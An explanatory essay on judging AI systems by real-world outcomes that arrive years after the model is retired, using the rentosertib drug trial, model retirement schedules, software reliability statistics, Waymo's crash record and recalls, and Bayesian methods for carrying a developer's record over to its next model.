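# When Real-World Outcomes Arrive After the AI Model Has Been Replaced

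## Why outcomes arrive after the model has been replaced

Outcome-based evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means judging an AI system by the real-world results of its work. Evaluators might check whether a drug it designed helps patients, whether a line of research it suggested succeeds, or whether software it wrote keeps running. The approach is most appealing where experts can no longer tell good work from bad by inspecting it. Its main difficulty is that some outcomes take years, while the companies that build the leading AI models replace them within months. The results therefore often concern a model that hardly anyone still uses, and people have to decide how much they can learn about the new model from the old one's record.

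The outcome delay is the time between an AI system's output and the real-world result by which people judge it. The release cycle is the time between a developer's successive leading models. A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers, which usually means that outsiders can't run it. Its successor is the later model that takes over its uses. An outcome record is the set of real-world results that one or more models accumulate over the years.

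### The case for judging AI by outcomes

For most of the field's history, evaluators compared AI systems with human experts. A bank would compare its fraud detector's verdicts with those of professional analysts, and a hospital would compare a diagnostic system with its doctors. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives two reasons why this standard is becoming less useful. Experts are often too expensive, too slow or unavailable, and AI systems now outperform them on some tasks. Checking also becomes harder as the work improves. Most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics, and checking a fluent summary of a book may require reading the book.

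Where possible, Huyen prefers to evaluate a system by its functional correctness, meaning how well it accomplishes its task. An evaluator might check whether a restaurant booking went through, how much faster the code runs, or how much energy a new schedule saved. The end result can be easier to judge than the steps towards it. Huyen points out that anyone can see who won a chess game, but it takes a strong player to rate a single move.

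Chess also shows how expert grading breaks down. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines grandmasters in 1970 grading the moves of early chess programs. Their grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades, but would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, the grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs can be ranked by playing one another instead, but medicine has no such alternative. Suppose an AI system reports a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. Anyone grading it against the radiologists will count an error. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the system was right, but only someone who goes back and compares the two scans will find out.

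Huyen discusses two substitutes for outcomes: asking another AI model to grade the work, and ranking models against each other. AI judges are quick and cheap, but they have biases, such as favouring their own answers, that don't affect a real outcome like the growth of a patient's tumour. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10 percent higher win rate, and Claude-v1 favoured its own by 25 percent.

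Even so, many tasks have no measurable outcome (Huyen's example is a good essay), and Huyen likens working only on the measurable ones to looking for a lost key under the lamppost. Manheim raises a problem that seems more serious for high-stakes uses. If an AI system recommends a treatment that looks wrong to the doctors, they will refuse to give it, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. An outcome record therefore covers only the advice that people chose to follow. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) adds that tests on tasks with real consequences are valuable but don't show why a system failed, which is one reason to keep testing its reasoning separately.

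### Quick outcomes and slow ones

Timing is not a problem when the result comes immediately. A programmer who asks for a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers can run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, pairs each problem with inputs and the outputs a correct program must give, so a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants check every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Neither kind of check needs a judge as capable as the author of the work. Epoch AI maintains a collection of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can evaluate any proposed solution. Even work beyond human ability can therefore be graded promptly if someone can specify in advance what counts as success.

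Forecasts take somewhat longer to check. Events settle questions about elections or company earnings within weeks or months, and nobody has to grade the answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on such questions. The model saw only information from before each event and gave a probability, and its reward depended on what then happened. The paper scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Training improved that score by 27 percent, and the trained model outperformed a related model with seven times as many parameters.

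Researchers can test a new forecasting model on old questions, as long as it has not learned the answers, because the events happen whether or not anyone acts on a forecast. In drug design, by contrast, there is a result only if someone makes the molecule and gives it to patients.

Research in general takes longer to show results. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published their central finding on modified messenger RNA in 2005. The first vaccines to rely on it reached the public in December 2020, and the Nobel Prize followed in 2023. For health research as a whole, an often-quoted average is 17 years from a finding to routine practice, although the number depends heavily on which events are chosen as the start and finish.

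Software outcomes can also take a long time to arrive, even though tests run in seconds, because tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory, shipped in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command shell, went unnoticed for about 25 years. These cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they probably overstate the usual delay. But they show that a program can pass its tests on the first day and have its most important outcome years later.

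### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company describes the drug's mid-stage trial as the first for any drug developed using AI in both steps.

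*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the target protein was chosen. A platform called PandaOmics used molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms then each ranked genes by their promise as targets. One kind took random walks through a network that links genes, diseases and other entities. Another used matrix factorization, which looks for a small number of patterns underlying a large table. The platform also included generative pretrained transformers, the family of models behind today's chatbots. After filters for novelty and for whether a small molecule could reach the protein, a kinase called TNIK ranked first among five leading candidates.

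The company had tested this method with what it calls a time machine approach. It trained the models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they picked out the targets that the drug industry later pursued. This is a sensible way to get an early answer, but it measures the industry's interest in a target, and a target that attracts interest may still not lead to a working drug.

A second platform, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Thirty generative models ran in parallel, producing structures and sharing scores. Chemists then made and tested a selection. The first compounds bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations cleared them too fast, so the team kept revising them until it had the molecule now called rentosertib (ISM001-055 or INS018_055 in the earlier papers). Any credit for the result therefore belongs to both the models and the chemists.

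The dates up to 2024 come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The dates for the final trial come from the company's plan, which Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico selects TNIK as the target |
| February 2021 | Insilico names the candidate molecule |
| 2021 | Testing in humans begins |
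| August 2024 | Last patient visit in the phase 2a trial |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the phase 2a results |
| September 2026 | Planned start of enrolment in phase 3 |
| December 2029 | First phase 3 results expected |
| September 2030 | Earliest approval on the company's timeline |

(Proffitt's article gives the start of enrolment as September 2025, but it dates from July 2026 and describes the trial as still to come, so the year is almost certainly a misprint.)

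AI shortened the early part of this history. Insilico took about 18 months to get from target to candidate, compared with an industry average that it puts at two and a half to four years. AI could do little to speed up the later stages. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Phase 3 will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites, and a better model would not shorten that follow-up.

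The phase 2a trial is so far the best evidence on whether the drug works. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects occurred at similar rates in all groups. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 mL among the 18 patients on the highest dose (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). It fell by an average of 20.3 mL among the 17 on placebo (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

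The difference between the two groups is about 119 mL, a gain large enough to matter to patients if it is real. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review from October 2026, puts the smallest clinically important change at about 80 mL. But the gain is uncertain, because a rough calculation that combines the two published intervals gives a plausible range from a loss of 11 mL to a gain of 248 mL, which just includes zero. Lung capacity after 12 weeks is also an early signal, a quantity that researchers measure soon and use in place of a later outcome. Patients care most about how long and how well they live. So six years after the AI system picked its target, the evidence was encouraging but incomplete, and results from the trial that should settle the matter will come about ten years after that choice.

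The methods have changed in the meantime. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026) reports that transformers are replacing recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, for most work on molecules written as text. For generating new molecules, diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise step by step into a valid structure, now outperform two older families, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. The paper describes the field as a whole, not Insilico's own software. Insilico still calls its overall platform Pharma.AI, as it did in 2019, but the models in it may have changed several times. A chemist deciding in 2030 whether to trust that year's system will have well-documented evidence from rentosertib, but it will be about the tools of 2019 to 2021.

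The rentosertib result will also cover only one drug. Mao and Yan report that roughly 90 percent of molecules that enter clinical trials fail, and they compare rentosertib with another AI-discovered candidate, a neuropsychiatric drug that was stopped in phase 1 over safety. Statistical analysis will have to wait for outcomes from many such programmes, most of which began later than rentosertib's.

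### How long models last

A model is replaced in two steps. First, its developer releases a better one. Later, often much later, the old model stops being available.

OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, on August 7, 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1 on November 12, according to the tracking site endoflife.date, so GPT-5 was the newest model in its line for 97 days. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5 and scheduled the shutdown for December 11, 2026. GPT-5 would then have been available for 16 months, about a fifth of that time as the latest version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also available for 16 months. Anthropic released it in June 2024, followed it with Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and retired it on October 28, 2025, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

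Lifetimes vary around these figures. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Opus 3 almost two years, while GPT-4 ran from March 2023 to October 2026. All are far shorter than the ten years between the choice of TNIK and the expected phase 3 results. Models can retire quickly even by the standards of academic publishing. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted model mentions in biomedical abstracts and found that 42 percent involved a model that had retired by publication or would do so within two years.

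Availability can also end at different times for different people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT application in March 2026, but software developers can keep using it through OpenAI's programming interface until April 2027. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for longer. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers learned in training that define a model) of its retired models, and hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point. For now, however, a request to a retired Claude model returns an error, and Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models hurts researchers who run comparative studies.

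Once a model is no longer the newest, its outcome record describes a system that many users have left, but a researcher can still run it and its successor on the same cases to see how much the two models differ. After the older model is retired, that comparison is usually impossible unless somebody saved its outputs beforehand. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models. These notice periods are long enough to save outputs but too short to wait for a slow outcome.

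### The generation gap

The generation gap is the number of releases between the model that produced an outcome and the model now in use. If releases come at a steady pace, it follows from a simple division:

generation gap = outcome delay ÷ release cycle

Phase 3 is planned to start seven years after the choice of TNIK. At one model release every six months, that is 14 generations of models.

OpenAI released a new model about every six months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between. It has since sped up to about one every two months, with eight releases after GPT-5 in a little over 15 months, ending with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. This counts each new version number of the general model. Anthropic's Opus line has moved at a similar speed, with seven successors to Opus 4 in about 16 months. The table gives the gap at both rates.

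| Outcome | Outcome delay | Gap at one release every six months | Gap at one release every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer check of a proof or a program | Minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour becomes visible on a later scan | 1 year | 2 | 6 |
| Software fault like Heartbleed comes to light | 2 years | 4 | 12 |
| From choice of TNIK to published phase 2a trial | About 6 years | 12 | 36 |
| From choice of TNIK to start of phase 3 | 7 years | 14 | 42 |
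| From choice of TNIK to phase 3 results | 10 years | 20 | 60 |

Nobody knows whether developers will keep up a two-month cycle for a decade, so the largest numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The division also counts every release equally, however much each one changed the model. Fourteen small updates could change a model less than a single redesign would, so we can only tell how similar successive models are by measuring them.

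The latest outcomes always concern a model released one full outcome delay ago. Waiting doesn't close this gap, because by the time results for this year's model arrive, its developer will have released as many newer models as it did during the previous wait. More frequent releases leave the results more models behind, even if trials take no longer than they used to. The only ways to narrow the gap are to get informative results sooner or to replace models less often.

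### Five views on the record of retired models

People disagree about how much such a record is worth. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a person believes about a quantity before seeing new data, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. Old results can supply the prior for a new model. One way to express how much they should count is the equivalent sample size, the number of new cases on the current model that would be equally informative. If 200 results from retired models are as informative as 20 from the current one, their equivalent sample size is 20. Whatever weight people give old results, they also have to account for nonstationarity, meaning that the process behind the data changes over time. Users bring different tasks and doctors adopt better standard treatments, so old data eventually no longer describe the current situation.

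The five main views are these:

- A model's record ends with the model, because its successor is a different system that may fail in ways the old one never did.
- A developer's record carries over to its next model, at some discount, because the same organization builds both with much the same data, methods and tests.
- Old outcomes remain usable for concordant cases, those on which the old and the new model give the same output, since the result follows from the output whichever model produced it.
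- Early signals, which statisticians call surrogates, can take the place of late outcomes if they have predicted such outcomes well in the past.
- The solution lies in how people run the test: they can keep a model fixed until its outcomes are in, or redesign the trial so that it evaluates something that outlasts any single model.

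## The case that a model's record ends with the model

On the strictest of the five views, each release has to build its own record from zero. Most releases will never build one for rare failures, because ruling those out takes a great deal of use and developers replace their models before they get that much.

Engineers raised this objection about self-driving cars before anyone raised it about chatbots. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that Google's cars had driven 1.9 million miles, but that Google and Tesla had kept updating their software along the way, so the newest version had not driven the distance its maker claimed. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes the same complaint about medical chatbots. Oxford researchers had found that people often got wrong health advice from AI. The columnist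 Kevin Roose replied that the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life."

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction r of its trials, and that the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If that chance is 5 percent or less and the system gets through anyway, statisticians conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below r. To find how many trials this takes, set (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

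n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the system fails once during the test, 95 percent confidence requires about 4.7 ÷ r trials.

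The formula also works in reverse. If a model handles 300 cases without error before its developer replaces it, those cases can only establish that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show the equivalent for injuries in two months, by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

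Those figures are minimums, because real fleets have accidents. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20 percent safer than people, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it existed. For deaths, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. For injuries, it would have to drive 161 million miles. A larger advantage takes fewer miles to confirm, because chance is less likely to explain it.

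These calculations assume that the fleet's failure rate stays constant. If the company changes the software every few weeks, the miles were driven by a series of different systems, and a strict critic would count only the miles driven since the latest change.

Cars are also an easy case in one respect, because people learn of a crash immediately. Testing a drug or a line of research also requires many trials, but each outcome takes time to arrive. By the time the first result arrives, newer models will have replaced the one that produced it, so if only the current model's own outcomes count, there will never be any to examine.

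### Littlewood and Strigini on very reliable software

The classic treatment of the problem predates modern AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability that regulators required of aircraft software. The usual requirement for critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

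They began with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Using Bayesian statistics, they calculated the probability that it would run for a further t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must have run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 114 years.

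An observer with a favourable prior could reach the same confidence sooner, but most of that confidence would have to come from the prior. In one of their examples, someone wants to show that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe the claim before the test starts.

Earlier products are an obvious source for such a belief. If a developer has built n products with the same method and all of them met the requirement, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should estimate the probability that the next product will meet the requirement as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of failure might be acceptable in a writing assistant, but not in an aircraft's flight controls.

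Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably too generous, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters. Engineers can often justify that assumption for physical structures. If a beam holds ten tonnes it will hold nine, and a slightly thicker beam will normally hold more. Software lacks this continuity, since a program can work on almost every combination of inputs and fail on one. Nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were, so nobody could calculate how much of the old record to carry over.

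They were also wary of repairs, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Most statistical models of the time left out this possibility, yet for critical software "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded." Suppose one software update in a hundred gives a driverless car a fault that kills someone every million miles. Averaged over all updates, that adds one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers cause. Even if earlier versions caused no deaths, a new release's expected death rate is at least that high unless there is some reason to think it doesn't have such a fault.

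Testing is also better at finding common faults than rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data showing that about a third of the faults in several large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. After many fixes, some large programs had reached a point where the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

Yet they still gave old evidence some weight. They would trust a product that had successful predecessors and had also passed a long test of its own more than a product with only one of these, though they didn't think the extra trust came anywhere near justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They also advised developers to change as little as possible between versions and to keep the interactions between a system's parts simple, which would make little sense if evidence from earlier versions counted for nothing. Their argument is therefore very strong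 for extremely rare failures and much weaker for common ones.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis are a good test of this view because they are updated often, have a very large record, and produce immediate outcomes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. That works out to about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and 3 serious ones instead of 58.

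The company made this comparison itself, but outside researchers have found similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

Waymo does not say how many software releases are behind its total. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, gives production dates for its fifth-generation driving system from March 2022 to May 2026. One release every two months would make 25 releases over those 50 months, and one a week would make more than 200. Waymo (2026) also describes a sixth-generation system with a new radar and new algorithms for rain and snow. That system may account for some of the latest miles.

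Waymo gives several reasons for pooling all versions of its system. Its mileage has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up much of the total. Dividing the record would also make each estimate less certain. In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers across all locations, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo adds that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers, which presumably differ more than successive versions of one system do.

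The pooled record measures how much Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far. The company uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new release is safe enough to use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that it applies before any major change, including safety-relevant software updates. So Waymo doesn't treat past miles as sufficient grounds for approving new software, although it says that good results on the road increase its confidence in the process.

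Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table applies the 3 ÷ r formula at that pace to estimate how much one release could show without its predecessors' records. The first three rows use Waymo's figures for human drivers, and the last uses RAND's national figure.

| To show a rate below that of human drivers for | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
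|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Less than 2 days |
| Crashes in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million | About 3 days |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 3½ weeks |
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | About 16 months |

A release could pass the injury test even with one or two injury crashes. Human drivers would have between seven and eight on average over 2 million miles, so two or fewer would be convincing evidence of an improvement. A release that matched Waymo's pooled record would meet that threshold about 85 percent of the time. For common injuries, then, it hardly matters whether old miles count, because a sceptic who ignores them would have to wait only a week for enough new ones.

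The published totals allow a rough check of this kind. Waymo (2026) also reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes in its previous update, which covered more than 220 million miles through March 2026. Subtracting that total from the later one leaves about 51 million miles for April to June. If the human crash rate stayed the same, the reduction in those three months was between about 80 and 85 percent, allowing for rounding. Recent software was therefore about as good at avoiding common injuries as earlier software, and pooling has not hidden a decline.

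A claim about deaths requires about 275 million miles of driving, and a release that lasted two months would collect about 35 million, roughly an eighth of that. Waymo's whole record through June 2026 falls just short of 275 million miles, and the company says that it has not driven far enough to make a statistically significant claim about fatalities. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, puts the requirement at about 300 million miles without a death, and adds that even this would work only if updates never created a new defect. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, he calculated that it would need about 20 years. At 4 million miles a week it would take about 17 months, so growth has largely solved the problem of distance. But no release is likely to stay unchanged for 17 months, which means that any claim about deaths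 has to rely on pooling miles across releases.

### An update that created a new failure

Koopman returned to the subject in December 2025, during a discussion of the RAND calculation on a mailing list for safety engineers. The first weakness Koopman listed in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) was that "every (weekly?) software update potentially invalidates previous experience." A week earlier, Waymo had reported a good example of this to the regulator.

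Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company issued a release that changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions interacted with these existing features so that a car waiting for a stopped school bus would sometimes register itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

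Miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault, because the combination that caused it did not yet exist. Littlewood and Strigini warned that interactions between parts could cause this sort of failure. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 citations, but it does not appear in the injury figures because it caused no collisions.

However, the fault in the new release came to light quickly. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and a corrected version reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. A new fault that shows up often can be found in fewer than 275 million miles, so the dangerous faults are those that are both new and rare.

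The correction may have been incomplete. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, two months after the update. It has not yet determined their cause.

A second recall points the other way. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in 13 separate events. Waymo did not trace this problem to any one release. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles and the whole fifth-generation system back to 2022, which suggests a weakness that passed from version to version. If faults can persist in this way, a record of earlier versions contains useful warnings about later ones. (Waymo's injury comparison covers only surface streets, so it had little to offer on freeways in any case.)

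In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman connects these recalls with an earlier one over flooded roads. Each time, Waymo made a quick fix and kept driving, and more incidents followed. Koopman wonders whether a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor data to steering, has made such fixes harder, but he gives no evidence that it has. If it has, it would also be harder to argue that changing one part of the system leaves the rest as it was.

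Companies that build these systems know about the problem. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), four people who work on testing automated driving suggested questions for research to address. One was how to build safety evidence that they can reuse as machine-learning models change and cars receive over-the-air updates.

### Pooling studies of GPT-4

An exchange of letters in October 2026 raised the same issue in medicine. Janni Leung and colleagues had published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, on language models in mental health care. Their literature search ran from November 2022 to March 2026. In one comparison, they pooled four studies each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found that GPT-4 had the higher sensitivity, meaning it missed a smaller share of the cases it should have found.

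In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that "GPT-4" was not one system. After the original release in March 2023, OpenAI issued several snapshots under the same name, and their behaviour differed measurably. Some studies reported only that they had used "ChatGPT," which could mean almost any of OpenAI's models at the time. The pooled figure for GPT-4 therefore described no system that a clinician could use. I², the usual statistic for disagreement between studies, can show that results vary more than chance would explain, but not whether the model versions are responsible. Zhang asked the authors to report the version and testing date for each study, and to check whether their results changed when they excluded studies with no stated version.

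In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accepted that versions matter but pointed out that medicine has always had this problem, since the treatments pooled in a meta-analysis are rarely identical across studies. They said that their appendix already listed versions and testing dates wherever the original studies gave them. The pooled figure, they wrote, is an average over several closely related models, and nobody should read it as the performance of a single one. They did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, since they had not formally tested the difference.

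The average that Johnson and colleagues defend is legitimate, but it doesn't show the clinician how well the model on the screen will do. A prediction interval is more useful for that. It gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, and it widens when past results vary more. The meta-analysis reported wide prediction intervals. Even so, a prediction interval assumes that the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini identified that assumption in 1993 as the hard one to check.

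### Where the view proves too much

Taken literally, the strict view would discard a product's record whenever anything about the product changed. Waymo would lose 271 million miles of evidence if it corrected a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen. A carmaker could learn nothing about a new model from last year's, nor could an airline learn about a new version of an aircraft from decades of flying the old one.

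There is also no obvious reason to consider only changes to the product. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability always refers to a product in a particular environment, and Koopman lists changes in the environment as another possible reason to discard past experience. If any change were enough, even an untouched release would lose its record when a new school term began. Every prediction uses evidence from one situation to judge another that is different in some way, so the useful question is which differences matter and how much.

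The critics themselves learn from earlier versions. Koopman sensibly cites three failed fixes as a reason to doubt the next one, which treats the record of old releases as evidence about a new one. Failures should arguably carry over more readily than successes, because a failure proves that something can go wrong, while a clean record shows only that it hasn't gone wrong yet. But that is a reason to give a good record less weight, not to ignore it.

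Koopman's wording is more careful than the strict view, since he says an update "potentially" invalidates experience. On this reading, anyone who wants to count old results has to explain why they still apply, with a stronger explanation for rarer or more serious failures. Statisticians have turned this idea into formal bounds that start from an assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old.

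For slow outcomes, the strict view also leaves people with no way to check whatever they use in place of the old record. A hospital that disregards every result from retired models still has to decide whether to use the current one. It will have to rely on test scores or the developer's assurances, for example, and it can't know how well those predict what happens to patients unless it looks at what happened with earlier models.

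## The case that a developer's record carries over to its next model

The outcomes of a developer's retired models are evidence about how well it builds models, and so about how its next model will perform. A developer builds successive models in much the same way and applies a similar standard when deciding whether to release them, and both affect how often the models fail. A hospital hiring a newly qualified doctor is in a similar position. It has no record of how that doctor's patients fare, but it may know how earlier graduates of the same medical school turned out, and it should take that into account.

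The argument depends on how much the developer's models have differed in their results, not on whether they work alike on the inside. If its last six models each succeeded on between 70 and 80 percent of cases, 75 percent is a much better guess for the seventh than 30 percent. If they ranged from 20 to 95 percent, the record would be of little help.

### A prior for the next model

Statisticians express this argument as a two-stage, or hierarchical, Bayesian model. In the first stage, each AI model's true success rate comes from a distribution with a mean and spread specific to the developer. In the second, each case the AI model handles succeeds with a probability equal to that rate. Statisticians can't observe the true rates directly, but they can estimate the old models' rates from their outcomes, and then estimate the developer's distribution from those rates. That distribution serves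 as the prior for the next model, before it has any outcomes of its own.

The spread between models determines how much the old results count. If the spread is zero, all the developer's models have the same success rate, and an old case counts as much as a new one. If the spread is huge, old cases count for almost nothing, as in the strict view that a record ends with the model. People who disagree about retired models can therefore restate much of their disagreement as a question about how large the spread is, and try to measure it.

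The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts this kind of reasoning. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) says that results from earlier generations of a device can sometimes predict the effects of a new one if the modifications are minor. It presents hierarchical models as a way to use earlier studies without simply adding their patients to those in the new study.

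### How much unlimited old data would be worth

Suppose a developer's models succeed on about half their cases. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a single outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of n outcomes has a variance of 0.25 ÷ n. Suppose also that the models' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between models is then 0.05² = 0.0025.

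Now imagine unlimited data on an unlimited number of retired models. We would know the developer's average exactly, but the next model would still differ from that average by an unknown amount, with a variance of 0.0025. To find how many fresh cases would give the same precision, set 0.25 ÷ n equal to 0.0025:

n = 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 100

The old record's equivalent sample size can never exceed 100, even if the record contains millions of cases. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the new model's success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

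Developers have a limited number of retired models, so the average estimated from those models is uncertain too. With four perfectly measured predecessors, that uncertainty adds a quarter of the between-model variance (0.0025) to the total, and the record is worth 0.25 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.000625) = 80 fresh cases. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, work through the case of a single predecessor. The between-model variance then counts twice, because the old and new models each differ from the average, so a single perfectly measured predecessor is worth 50 fresh cases. The table extends the calculation to predecessors with limited data.

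| Old record | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|
| One model with 1,000 cases | 48 |
| One model with unlimited cases | 50 |
| Four models with unlimited cases each | 80 |
| Ten models with 100 cases each | 83 |
| Unlimited models with unlimited cases each | 100 |

A thousand old cases provide as much evidence as 48 fresh ones if they all come from one model, and as much as 83 if they come from ten. A given number of old outcomes is therefore more informative when spread over many models. Frequent releases, which are a serious problem for the strict view, are a modest advantage here.

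If outcomes take years, a new model has none on the day of its release, so an old record equivalent to 80 or 100 outcomes is a large improvement. For comparison, the phase 2a trial of rentosertib had only 71 patients. Once the new model has a few thousand outcomes of its own, the old record hardly matters.

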